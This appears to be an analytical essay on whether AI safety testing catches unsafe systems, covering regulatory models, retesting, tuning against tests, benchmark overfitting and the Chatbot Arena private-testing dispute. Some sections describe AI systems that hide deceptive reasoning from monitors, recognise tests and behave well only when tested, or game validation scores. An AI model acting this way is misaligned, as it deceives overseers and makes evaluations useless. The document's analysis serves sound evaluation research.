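Deterrence can also fail when a company is uncertain how good its product is. Tetenov's 2014 paper shows that the condition still works for some common kinds of data if each improvement in a product's quality adds no more to the company's gain than the previous one did. In its counterexample, where this assumption fails, approval is worth nothing to the company if the product is harmful, 1 if it makes no difference and 10 if it is good, and the trial costs 0.5. A company that thinks its product is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be good expects a profit of 0.34 from testing it, while the regulator expects a loss. An AI developer hoping for one enormously profitable product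 among many poor ones could be in a similar position.

### When a strict test keeps good products away

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies a company that chooses both whether to take part and how much evidence to collect. The company knows how often its product works. The regulator announces a threshold $\alpha$ and approves the product if one no better than existing products would have at most an $\alpha$ probability of doing at least as well in the trial. A higher $\alpha$ makes the test easier to pass. The company pays a fixed cost plus an amount for each trial subject, and picks the number of subjects that maximizes its expected profit.

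Companies with better products have more to gain from a trial, so for any $\alpha$, only those with products above a certain quality, the *participation threshold*, take part. The threshold falls as the test becomes easier, and at a critical value $\hat\alpha$ it equals the quality of existing products.

If the test is stricter than $\hat\alpha$, companies submit only products that improve on existing ones, so no bad product can pass. Loosening the test up to $\hat\alpha$ brings in more good products but no bad ones. Beyond $\hat\alpha$, every company with a good product already takes part, and loosening the test further helps those products pass but also attracts bad ones. Hossain and colleagues prove that as the test loosens, false passes stay at zero up to $\hat\alpha$ and then rise, while false fails never rise. A regulator therefore gains nothing from a test stricter than $\hat\alpha$,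 however much it fears false passes.

These false fails include good products that companies never submit. The failure rate among only the good products they do submit can rise when the regulator loosens a very strict test, because the newly submitted products are only slightly better than existing products and fail more often than those companies were already submitting. In a simulation where existing products worked 50% of the time, loosening the test raised that rate when the average candidate worked 53% of the time, but not when it worked 67% of the time. A regulator that looked only at its own records could conclude that an easier test was hurting good products when it was helping them.

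A regulator can also underestimate the damage from tightening a test if it looks only at the systems submitted. Suppose a test costs \$10 million, and 300 of the 900 safe systems are specialised products for which a pass is worth only \$15 million. With a 90% chance of passing, submission is worth \$13.5 million on average, so their developers submit. If a stricter test passes only 60% of safe systems, submission is worth \$9 million and they stay away. The evaluator then receives 600 safe systems and rejects 240, a false-fail rate of 40%. With the 300 that were never submitted, 540 of the 900 safe systems (60%) go without a pass.

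Hossain and colleagues compare their model with public estimates of costs and revenues for cancer drugs, cardiovascular drugs and vaccines. For a drug with roughly median revenue in each category, $\hat\alpha$ is close to 0.05, a threshold the FDA commonly uses. For a cancer drug that earns about \$5 billion, $\hat\alpha$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 5% test may be keeping out effective drugs with smaller markets. The comparison shows only that the model gives plausible numbers, because it includes no data on which companies stayed away or why.

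The fixed costs in these estimates also include research and development, with a median of about \$650 million for cancer drugs. A company deciding whether to run a trial has already spent some of that money and can't recover it by staying away. Counting only future spending would lower the estimated deterrence. This may partly explain why Bates and colleagues, who count \$50 million, are more worried about loose standards.

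### Large companies, small companies and long trials

These models assume that the regulator commits to a test in advance. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, study a regulator that decides after seeing which products companies submit. In their model, a company knows whether its product is a strong or a weak prospect, but nobody knows its true quality. The company can run up to two public experiments, each of which succeeds or fails, and then submit the product or give up. The regulator would be willing to approve a strong prospect after one success but would want two from a weak one.

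Suppose a company submits a product after a single successful experiment. The regulator can't tell whether the product is a strong or weak prospect, and if it approved everything, every company with a weak prospect would submit early. It therefore rejects just enough products to make those companies indifferent between submitting now and running another experiment. A large company can usually run another experiment cheaply, so a few rejections are enough to discourage it from submitting a weak prospect early. As a result, the regulator approves most of what large companies submit, including more bad products than it approves from small companies. A small company finds experiments expensive and is more tempted to submit at once, so the regulator has to reject more of its products, including more good ones.

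The pattern reverses after a longer period of testing. A company whose first experiment failed and whose second succeeded could have given up after the failure if it had a weak prospect. Continuing was expensive for a small company, so the regulator treats its persistence as a good sign and approves more of its products. As a result, bad approvals are more common among small companies, and wrongful rejections are more common among large ones, for which continuing was cheap. If experiments are expensive enough, every company with a weak prospect gives up after a failure, and the regulator can approve the remaining products without making either error.

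Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about bad approvals on FDA data, using a company's previous experience as a measure of its size. They had no direct record of bad approvals, so they used serious safety revisions to a drug's label (196 drugs) and withdrawals from foreign markets (1,071 drugs) as signs of them. Among larger companies' drugs with long development times, more experience went with fewer bad approvals in both datasets, as the model predicts. For short development times, the only statistically significant relationship in the opposite direction was in one group of 18 drugs. They did not test the predictions about wrongful rejections, because it is hard to find out which rejected drugs would have worked.

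In this model, a higher submission cost makes the regulator more likely to approve a bad product once a company submits it, because the regulator takes the company's willingness to pay as a sign of quality and approves more submissions. In Tetenov's model, a fee deters bad products because the regulator uses the same test whoever applies. A fee therefore screens out bad products reliably only if the evaluator doesn't become more lenient towards developers that pay it.

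Fees may matter less than delay. A 1992 US law introduced fees for drug applications, which reached \$573,500 by the 2004 financial year. The FDA had estimated that an extra month on the market was worth an average of \$10 million to a company. The fees paid for more reviewers and faster decisions, so Carpenter and Ting argue that the law lowered the overall cost of submitting a drug. They find some evidence that faster approval was associated with fewer bad approvals, but acknowledge that other changes after 1992 could explain it.

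### How far the models apply to AI

A free test removes the cost meant to deter developers. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a regulator deliberately pays part of the cost of testing to improve social welfare. Free testing extends this subsidy to the full cost. As the developer's cost $c$ approaches zero, only a test that almost never passes an unsafe system can deter its developer. Training costs don't deter submission, however large they are, because the developer has already spent the money.

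The main remaining cost is delay. Suppose a system would earn \$1 billion at a steady rate over 20 months before a newer one replaces it. Each month of delay costs \$50 million, or 5% of the gain, so a test that misses 10% of unsafe systems would have to delay release by more than two months to deter their developers from submitting them. Some testers described tests to Axios that last only days, which is far too short. A test may cause no delay if it runs while the developer prepares the release.

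Where testing is voluntary, staying away doesn't mean giving up the market. The relevant gain is then the extra profit from having a pass, and the developer also has to consider what a public failure would cost. If that loss is $L$, the developer submits when

$$pG - (1-p)L > c$$

Suppose the test is free, safe systems pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%. If a pass adds \$50 million and a failure costs \$200 million, submitting a safe system gains its developer \$25 million on average, while submitting an unsafe one loses \$175 million. Developers therefore submit only safe systems. They can still sell the unsafe ones, though, and customers may not realize that a system without a result is probably unsafe. If a pass adds only \$10 million, developers don't submit safe systems either, because they would lose \$11 million on average.

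Deterrence also depends on what developers know. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom know whether a drug works, and AI developers have a similar problem when no reference standard exists. If every developer in the example thinks its system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, each expects to pass 82% of the time. A fee then deters all of them if it is above \$820 million and none if it is below. Either way, there is no selection, because developers submit unsafe and safe systems at the same rate.

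A fee gives developers a reason to learn more before they submit, but they may learn only whether the system will pass, because their profit depends on that and not on whether the system is safe. Suppose developers pre-screen with a test that shares all the evaluator's errors. The 820 systems that pass in private, 10 of them unsafe, are certain to pass again, so each is worth submitting at any fee below \$1 billion. The fee deters only developers whose systems would have failed, so the unsafe share of passes stays at 1.2%. A fee can reduce false passes only if developers know something about safety that the test does not measure.

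In the models of Tetenov and of Shi and colleagues, good products are also assumed to earn at least as much as bad ones. This is plausible for drugs, since doctors may stop prescribing one that doesn't work. But a hazardous AI capability can come with a valuable one. For example, a system that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Suppose a pass is worth \$3 billion for an unsafe system and \$300 million for a safe one. The fee would have to exceed \$300 million to deter developers of unsafe systems, but developers of safe systems would stay away at any fee above \$270 million. With this test, no fee can deter only the developers of unsafe systems if a pass is worth more than nine times as much for an unsafe system as for a safe one.

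The ratio $c/G$ does not include the harm an unsafe system might do to other people. A developer whose system could cause \$1 million of damage faces the same calculation as one whose system could cause \$100 billion, unless it expects to pay for the damage after release. Even a fee large enough to reflect the harm would not deter a developer that wrongly believes its system is safe. If one such mistake could be catastrophic, the evaluator has to rely on the test's sensitivity.

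## What happens when a developer can try again until something passes?

The calculations so far mostly cover systems that take the evaluator's test once. A developer whose system fails can often try again, in one of three ways. It can ask for a *retest* of the same system. It can make a *fresh draw*, discarding the failed system and training a new one without using the test result. Or it can *tune against the test*, using the test or a close copy of it to guide changes to the system until it passes. Someone who sees only the final pass can't tell which method the developer used, and the chance that the system is unsafe may be very different for each.

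### Retesting the same system

A second attempt can give a different verdict because chance plays a part in most AI tests. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and a dangerous one the next time. An evaluator may also use a new sample of prompts or different red-teamers. If all of a test's mistakes come from this kind of chance, each attempt is independent of the others, and an unsafe system passes at least once in $n$ attempts with probability

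$$1 - Se^n$$

If the test has a sensitivity of 90%, an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing in one attempt and a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The table shows the results for the same 1,000 systems, 100 of them unsafe, when each can take the test until it passes or runs out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Unsafe that pass | Safe that pass | Unsafe share of passes |
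|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 19 | 891 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 27 | 899 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 41 | 900 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 65 | 900 | 6.7% |
| No limit | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Retests also give safe systems that wrongly failed another chance to pass. On the first attempt, 90 safe systems and 90 unsafe ones fail. On the second, 81 of those safe systems pass and only 9 of the unsafe ones do, so allowing a retest may be worthwhile if a false pass isn't catastrophic. That leaves 9 safe systems and 81 unsafe ones for the third attempt, when about 8 of each pass. On a fourth attempt, about 7 more unsafe systems pass, and fewer than one safe one.

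The chance that a passing system is unsafe therefore depends heavily on how many attempts it needed. The chance is 1.2% for a system that passes on its first attempt, 10% on its second, 50% on its third and 90% on its fourth. Someone who knows only that a system passed within four attempts would put the chance at 3.7% in every case.

Retries let more unsafe systems through because testing stops at the first pass and the failures are ignored. If the evaluator ran the test three times on every system and required at least two passes, only 0.3% of the approved systems would be unsafe, compared with 2.9% when one pass in three is enough.

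Retests can also make a fee less effective as a deterrent. When a pass was worth \$1 billion, a fee just above \$100 million deterred developers who knew that their systems were unsafe. If one fee covers ten attempts, it has to exceed \$651 million. If developers pay for each attempt separately, a fee just above \$100 million is still enough, because each attempt has the same 10% chance of success and loses money on average.

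None of this applies when a test makes the same errors on every attempt. If an unsafe system passes because the test doesn't cover its particular hazard, it will pass every time. Retrying then doesn't change the results, as with a private test that shares all the evaluator's errors, and the unsafe share stays at 1.2%. The 90 safe systems that the test wrongly rejects will also keep failing.

Most tests probably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose that 5 of the 100 unsafe systems always pass and the other 95 each have about a 5% chance of passing by luck. With one attempt each, 10 unsafe systems still pass on average, but with ten attempts each, about 45 do. An evaluator therefore can't work out how much retests matter from a stated false-pass rate of 10% alone. Testing a few systems repeatedly and counting how often the verdict changes could give a better estimate.

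### Training a new system after each failure

AI safety researchers have debated what happens when a developer discards systems that fail its test and trains new ones. In an example from that debate, the developer's training methods produce an unsafe system 90% of the time, and its test correctly classifies 90% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. Of 1,000 systems trained this way, 90 of the 100 safe ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 unsafe ones, so a system that passes is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

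Now suppose the developer discards every system that fails, trains another with the same methods, and releases the first one that passes. The released system still has a 50% chance of being unsafe, whether it was the first system tested or the twentieth, because each new system has the same 10% chance of being safe and the test didn't influence how the developer trained it.

The number of unsafe systems released does grow, however, because developers that would have released nothing keep going until they have something to release.

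| Systems a developer may train | Releases an unsafe system | Releases a safe system | Releases nothing | Unsafe share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% | 50% |
| 5 | 31% | 31% | 37% | 50% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 50% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

With 100 such developers, unlimited attempts raise the expected number of unsafe releases from 9 to 50. The risk to a customer who picks an approved system at random stays the same, but a government that wants to prevent any dangerous release has a much bigger problem. The effect is small when most systems are safe. At the 10% base rate of unsafe systems used earlier, each developer's chance of releasing an unsafe system rises from 1% to 1.2%.

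Critics of the example object that a developer's attempts are unlikely to be independent. The same people come up with the training methods, often using similar data and ideas, and the problem may be easy for nearly every method or hard for all of them. One failed attempt is therefore evidence that the next will also produce an unsafe system.

This can make unlimited attempts worse for the customer too. Suppose half the developers have a method that produces a safe system 20% of the time, and the other half have a method that never does. Overall, 10% of systems are safe, as before. If each developer trains one system, half of those that pass are safe. But developers with the useless method pass only 10% of the time, compared with 26% for the others, so a one-attempt limit keeps many of them out of the market. With unlimited attempts, every developer eventually releases something. About 69%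 of the releases from the better developers are safe and none of the rest are, so the safe share falls from 50% to about 35%.

Here, too, the number of failures would be useful. A system that passes on its developer's first attempt has a 50% chance of being safe, while one that passes after nine others have failed has a 21% chance, because its developer probably has the useless method.

Training a new system for each attempt also can't make up for a poor test. If only 1% of systems are safe and a safe system is just twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one, about 2% of the systems that pass are safe. Adding a second test helps if it makes different errors. In the original example, requiring a system to pass two equally accurate tests with independent errors raises its chance of being safe from 50% to 90%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises only to 63%. The developer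 also has to train more systems before one passes, an average of about eleven with two independent tests, compared with between five and six with one test.

### Tuning a system until it passes

A developer that has spent heavily on a failed system will usually prefer to change it rather than start again. This is often right, since a failed test can lead engineers to a real fault. But a change that gets the system through the test may not make it safe.

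Suppose that for every unsafe system that fails, there is a very similar unsafe system that passes. For example, a system that gives dangerous advice may need only a little extra training to refuse the evaluator's questions, while still answering them when they are reworded. If the developer includes the test in training and penalises failure, training will tend to find the easiest change that removes the penalty. In the worst case, this change always hides the hazard. All 1,000 systems in the last example then pass, including the 900 unsafe ones. A pass is no longer evidence of safety, because 90% of the systems that pass are unsafe, the same as the base rate.

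*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed signs of deception. The model eventually learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour. Anyone who then judged the model by reading its reasoning would have been misled, even though this check had worked before.

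Some AI safety researchers conclude that developers should never train against a test for hidden misbehaviour and should use it only for *validation*, which means judging finished systems. Others reply that the worst case is only one possibility, because training against a test can also make systems safer. Bayes' rule covers both effects:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

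The first fraction on the right is the ratio of safe to unsafe systems that training produces. The second measures how well the test distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. With fresh draws, the first is 1/9 and the second is 9, so safe and unsafe systems are equally common among those that pass. Tuning will probably reduce the second fraction but may increase the first.

In the example, 810 of the 900 unsafe systems fail before tuning. If tuning removes the hazard from half of these and hides it in the other half, and all the safe systems pass, then 505 safe systems and 495 unsafe ones will pass. That is about the same proportion of safe systems as fresh draws would give, even though the test can no longer tell safe systems from unsafe ones. If tuning removes the hazard in more than half the cases, it does better than fresh draws, and the developer doesn't have to discard any systems.

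Whether this is likely depends on the test and on when the developer uses it. Defenders of training against safety tests argue that it can work well early on, when a model isn't yet capable enough to exploit gaps in the test and good behaviour it learns may persist. They accept that the same test may then be useless as a final check. Tuning can also make a system's behaviour worse if the test rewards the wrong thing. For instance, a test that penalises admitting mistakes would favour systems that conceal them.

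Retrying also blurs the distinction between training and validation. Developers rarely choose their next method at random after a failure. They keep what scored well and try variations on it. Suppose a developer has two training methods. Method A produces safe systems 20% of the time, and 26% of its systems pass the test. Method B never produces a safe system, but 60% of its systems pass because they have a hazard that the test usually misses. If the developer tries each method twenty times and adopts the one with more passes, it will almost certainly choose method B, and every system it releases will be unsafe. Although the developer tested only finished systems and discarded all the failures, it still used the test to choose how to train.

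The risk therefore depends on how strongly the test result influences the next system. Adding the result directly to the training objective creates the most pressure to hide a hazard. Keeping the better of two versions creates less. Finding and fixing the cause of a failure creates less still, because the engineers are aiming at the fault rather than the score. But if they stop looking as soon as the system passes, any fault the test misses will remain.

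A developer could also train against some tests and keep others for the final check. As with pre-screening, this works best when the tests don't share their errors.

### How much does reusing a test inflate scores?

Machine-learning researchers have long worried that repeated testing can lead to models that *overfit* to a test set, meaning they do better on those examples than on new examples of the same kind. If someone tries many models on one test set and picks the one with the highest score, that score may be partly due to luck.

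*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the gap between a winning version's score and its performance on new data the "winner's curse". Suppose ten versions of a system are equally good, and chance typically moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring version will score about 3 points above its true level on average. A developer that privately tests many versions on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena can benefit from the same effect.

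In theory, the inflation could be much larger if the developer uses each score to choose the next model. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite a worst-case result for tests with two possible answers, where the inflation can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ models have been scored on $n$ examples. With 100 models and 10,000 examples, this is about 10 percentage points, ignoring a constant factor. They show that more possible answers reduce the risk, and note that there was little concrete evidence of serious overfitting in popular benchmarks.

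The best early evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants see their scores on one part of the test set throughout a competition, but their scores on a separate part, which they see only at the end, decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

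A few competitions had larger gaps, usually because the test set was very small or the organisers hadn't divided it at random. In one competition on decoding brain activity, for instance, the visible and hidden examples came from different people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that differences between the test data and later data may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

More recent experiments are also fairly reassuring. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they drew 30 combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how quickly the model learns. They picked the best of the 30 models twice, first by its score on the test set and then by its score on separate validation data.

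Choosing by test score inflated the results on every benchmark. But on the two image benchmarks, the model chosen by test score scored no higher than the one chosen by validation score in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same model. On a benchmark for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, this happened in only 13% of runs. Across these three benchmarks, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 types of model. The ranking of the models barely changed when the researchers chose every model by its test score. But a comparison between a model chosen by test score and one chosen by validation score would still favour the one chosen by test score.

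Fregonara and colleagues also trained models on the test examples themselves. Accuracy rose to between 98.9% and 100% because the models nearly memorised the answers. This extreme form of tuning inflated accuracy far more than picking from 30 randomly chosen combinations, which resembles a set of fresh draws.

Other work on choosing settings has found a similar pattern. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no such overfitting in about 60% of the searches it analysed. According to a summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), the overfitting was mild in most of the rest, but in a few it was bad enough that the search chose a model that did worse on new data than one with simple default settings.

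Bertran and colleagues studied a case closer to deliberate tuning, in which AI agents rewrote training code for up to several hundred rounds, using a score on validation data to decide what to try next. The agents worked on eight datasets covering images, language and other tasks. Their models did about as well on new data as on the data used for scoring, even though each round built on the last. The agents did just as well when they were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best, and not its score.

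Bertran and colleagues favour the explanation that good strategies are usually simple. When they reduced an agent's strategy to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a new agent without access to the validation data, the new agent matched the original model or came close in 38 of 41 cases. A strategy that short can't contain much information about individual test examples.

The result changed when the agents could see the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points the researchers checked, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on new data. Many agents had trained their models on the validation examples. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy, in some tasks by using small validation sets or adding wrong labels, so this is not an estimate of how often developers overfit. It does show that access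 to the questions can inflate validation results far more than access to the scores.

A test that reports many separate scores may also be easier to overfit than one that reports a single score. A developer learns little from an overall ranking unless a model beats the previous best, but when tasks or hazards are scored separately, many more models can be best at something and each result gives the developer more information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that with separate scores, the number of test examples needed to guard against the worst case grows much faster with the number of submissions. They also produced misleading winners on real benchmarks by deliberately exploiting such feedback, but they do not establish how often this happens in ordinary development. Safety tests often cover several hazards, so the good record of single-score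 benchmarks may not carry over to them.

Even a slightly inflated score can matter when a test has a cutoff. Suppose a system needs 90 points to pass, its true level is 88, and chance typically moves its score by 2 points. It has about a 16% chance of passing. A developer with ten equally good versions has about an 82% chance that at least one passes, even though the true level of every version is below the cutoff. Retrying can therefore turn a fail into a pass, even if it might hardly change how different developers' systems rank.

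These experiments also compare performance on one set of examples with performance on similar new ones, so they don't show whether the test measures the right thing. A developer might tune a system until it gives harmless answers to every question of the kind the evaluator asks, including new ones. The system would show no overfitting by this measure, but it could still be dangerous when users ask other kinds of questions. Kaggle competitors also had a reason to avoid overfitting, since the hidden examples decided who won. A developer that only needs to pass a known test has less reason to care how its system performs elsewhere.

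### Systems that behave differently when tested

New test examples are especially unhelpful if a system behaves well only when it is being tested. Volkswagen deliberately built diesel cars that did this, with software that detected an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode. Kovařík and colleagues stress that selection can produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

Some weeds have evolved to look like the crops they grow among, because farmers pulled out the ones that looked different. This happened without any intent to deceive. In another case, researchers evolving simple digital organisms tried to prevent fast reproduction by measuring each organism's reproduction rate during test periods and removing the fast ones. The population evolved to reproduce slowly during the tests and quickly at other times.

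Repeated testing favours unsafe AI systems that behave safely only during tests. Suppose one of 100 unsafe systems always behaves safely during tests, and each of the other 99 has an independent 10% chance of passing each round. After one round, about 11 systems remain, and the one that always passes makes up 9% of them. Its share rises to about half after two rounds and 91% after three.

The testing has still done a lot of good by removing about 99 of the 100 unsafe systems, but further rounds of the same test can't remove the one that is left. If the developer builds its next systems by modifying the survivors, most of the unsafe ones among the new systems may inherit behaviour that the test can't detect. Fresh draws, which the developer trains without reference to the systems that passed, avoid this.

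Kovařík and colleagues use a simple model to show how much the value of a test depends on whether the system can recognise it. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. Before the test, there is a 50% chance that the assistant has an undesirable goal that leads it to write such code. If an assistant with that goal writes insecure code at random in 1% of tasks, it has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. If it can recognise the test and writes insecure code only after release, it always passes, and a pass leaves the company as uncertain as before, even with 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000.

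The result is more encouraging if the assistant can't tell tests from real use. In one version of the model, the assistant best serves its own goal by writing insecure code about once in every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about ten times over the next 10,000 tasks. The test catches most such assistants and limits the harm done by the rest, because misbehaving more often would make them less likely to pass.

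Real systems probably fall between these extremes. Some models can already tell that they are being tested, and Kovařík and colleagues mention one that recognised the purpose of its evaluation. Testing can fail even if a system doesn't recognise every test. In another version of their model, an assistant misbehaves only when it sees unmistakable evidence that it is in real use, which happens occasionally. More tests would never catch it, because they don't contain that evidence.

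## How much did private testing change scores on Chatbot Arena?

The best-documented case of AI developers choosing which test results to publish comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison calls it one of the most influential leaderboards for language models and says that people now use its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. The organisation that runs it began as a project at UC Berkeley, became LMArena and now calls itself Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argues that a few large developers inflated their scores by testing many versions in private and publishing only the best.

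Chatbot Arena measures which answers voters prefer. It doesn't try to detect unsafe systems and has no passing score, so the number of points a developer can gain there is a poor guide to how often an unsafe system would pass a test for hazards. The developer is in a similar position in both kinds of test, though. It can test several versions, see all the results and release one, while the public sees only the score of the released version.

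### How votes become a score

If the operators simply averaged each model's wins, a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look too good. They use the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

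The operators find the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then convert each strength $\beta$ to an Arena score of $1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\beta$. On this scale, a model should win 64% of its votes against a model 100 points below it, and 51.4% against one 10 points below.

Chatbot Arena estimates each score from a limited number of votes, so scores include some chance error. Singh and colleagues put the typical error (one standard deviation) at about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes for a model that meets opponents of similar strength. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

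### Finding the private models

To test an unreleased model, a developer gives the operators access, and they enter it under an anonymous label. Once the model has enough votes, the operators tell the developer its score and remove it. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also lets the developer withdraw the model before then. Only publicly available models appear on the leaderboard, so voters never learn how an abandoned version scored. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public ones.

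Singh and colleagues identified private models by using prompts such as "Who are you?" Between January and March 2025, their program collected 5,864 battles on the site, about 150 a day. The operators discard votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ranking. The researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta was about to release Llama 4, and they found another 16 of its private models on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. They could not identify 14 models.

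Models' replies about who made them can be wrong. Some of the private entries were LMArena's own routers, programs that pass each prompt to one of several models, and their replies named OpenAI or Google as the developer. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from no more than four replies each. But 14 of the others named Meta or Llama more than 20 times each, and LMArena's reply to the paper did not dispute the count. The three months also included the run-up to a Meta launch, so the paper may have undercounted other developers' tests.

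Singh and colleagues could not tell from the count how much Meta gained. They had no access to the private scores, so they could not check whether Meta released the highest-scoring version or how far ahead of the others it was. They estimated the possible gain with simulations and an experiment of their own.

### Why the highest of several scores is too high

A developer that publishes its highest score benefits from the winner's curse, even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose it submits two copies of one model, and each score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Both are too low only one time in four, so the higher score is 5 points too high on average. With five copies, the average error rises to 9.4 points.

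Arena scores vary more smoothly, but the same thing happens. If each copy gets 3,000 votes, the highest score among ten identical copies will be about 10 points too high on average. With 27 copies the excess is about 13 points, and with 50 it is about 14. Singh and colleagues use the approximation

$$\text{expected excess} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

for $N$ copies with $n$ votes each. It gives 17.7 points for 50 copies, somewhat more than the exact calculation. Either way, extra copies add less and less, while extra votes steadily reduce the excess.

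The simulation that attracted the most attention produced much larger gains because its versions differed in true quality. They varied around an average of 1,200 points, as might happen if a developer trained several versions with different data or settings. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. In a second simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a rival by testing several versions while the rival submitted one.

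The researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard in March 2025, using models from Cohere, where some of them worked.

| What they submitted | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,069 | 1,052 | 17 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,097 | 1,059 | 38 | 9 |

The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 17. The gap also exaggerates the benefit of choosing, because a developer that keeps the better of two scores gains only half the gap, or 8.5 points here, compared with picking one at random. If the margins are 95% intervals, the expected gain from choosing between two identical copies with this many votes is about 6 points.

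Before the experiment, each version of the larger model did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The 38-point gap between their Arena scores is a little over twice its standard error, again assuming 95% intervals, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them. One pair is too few to show how large such differences usually are.

### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomes some of the paper's recommendations but disputes most of its numbers. It says that a developer that tests 50 versions gains around 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain falls to zero as new users vote. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains the calculation, which simulated identical submissions starting from real Arena data. LMArena objects that, for the disputed simulation, Singh and colleagues drew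 scores from a bell curve without simulating any votes, so the result depended entirely on the width they chose for the curve. It also says that their simulation confuses lucky scores with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job.

The two sides' estimates of how much luck alone can raise a score are fairly close. If a developer tests 50 identical copies of a model and keeps the best score, the gain is 18 points by the critics' formula, 14 by the exact calculation, and 11 in LMArena's simulation. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the versions.

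LMArena's figure of 11 points assumes 3,000 votes. The excess from luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so it would be about 13 points at 2,000 votes, the number after which LMArena was announcing scores for models tested before release, and about 19 points at 1,000, the minimum in its later policies. The excess is largest at launch, before many new votes have come in. If the operators pool old and new votes, an 11-point excess from 3,000 private votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000.

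LMArena correctly points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the experiment gives no evidence that the copies differ in quality. But Singh and colleagues already knew that the copies were the same, and were arguing that a developer could publish the luckier score. Because the margins overlap, readers who take them into account would not be misled by much.

LMArena also denies favouring large developers. It says that any developer may submit any number of versions, within the system's capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promises to state explicitly in future that developers may test several versions, so smaller developers may not have known that they could. Singh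 and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena also says that 40.9% of the models on the leaderboard are open, compared with the paper's figure of 8.8%, which left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

### Luck, better versions and voters' tastes

Much of this dispute is about what counts as inflation. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions with 3,000 votes each and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how much of that version's lead over the average version is real and how much is luck, for different standard deviations in the versions' true quality.

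| Spread in true quality | Average lead of the chosen version | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 5 points | 15.1 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| 10 points | 22.1 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| 20 points | 39.2 | 35.6 | 3.6 |

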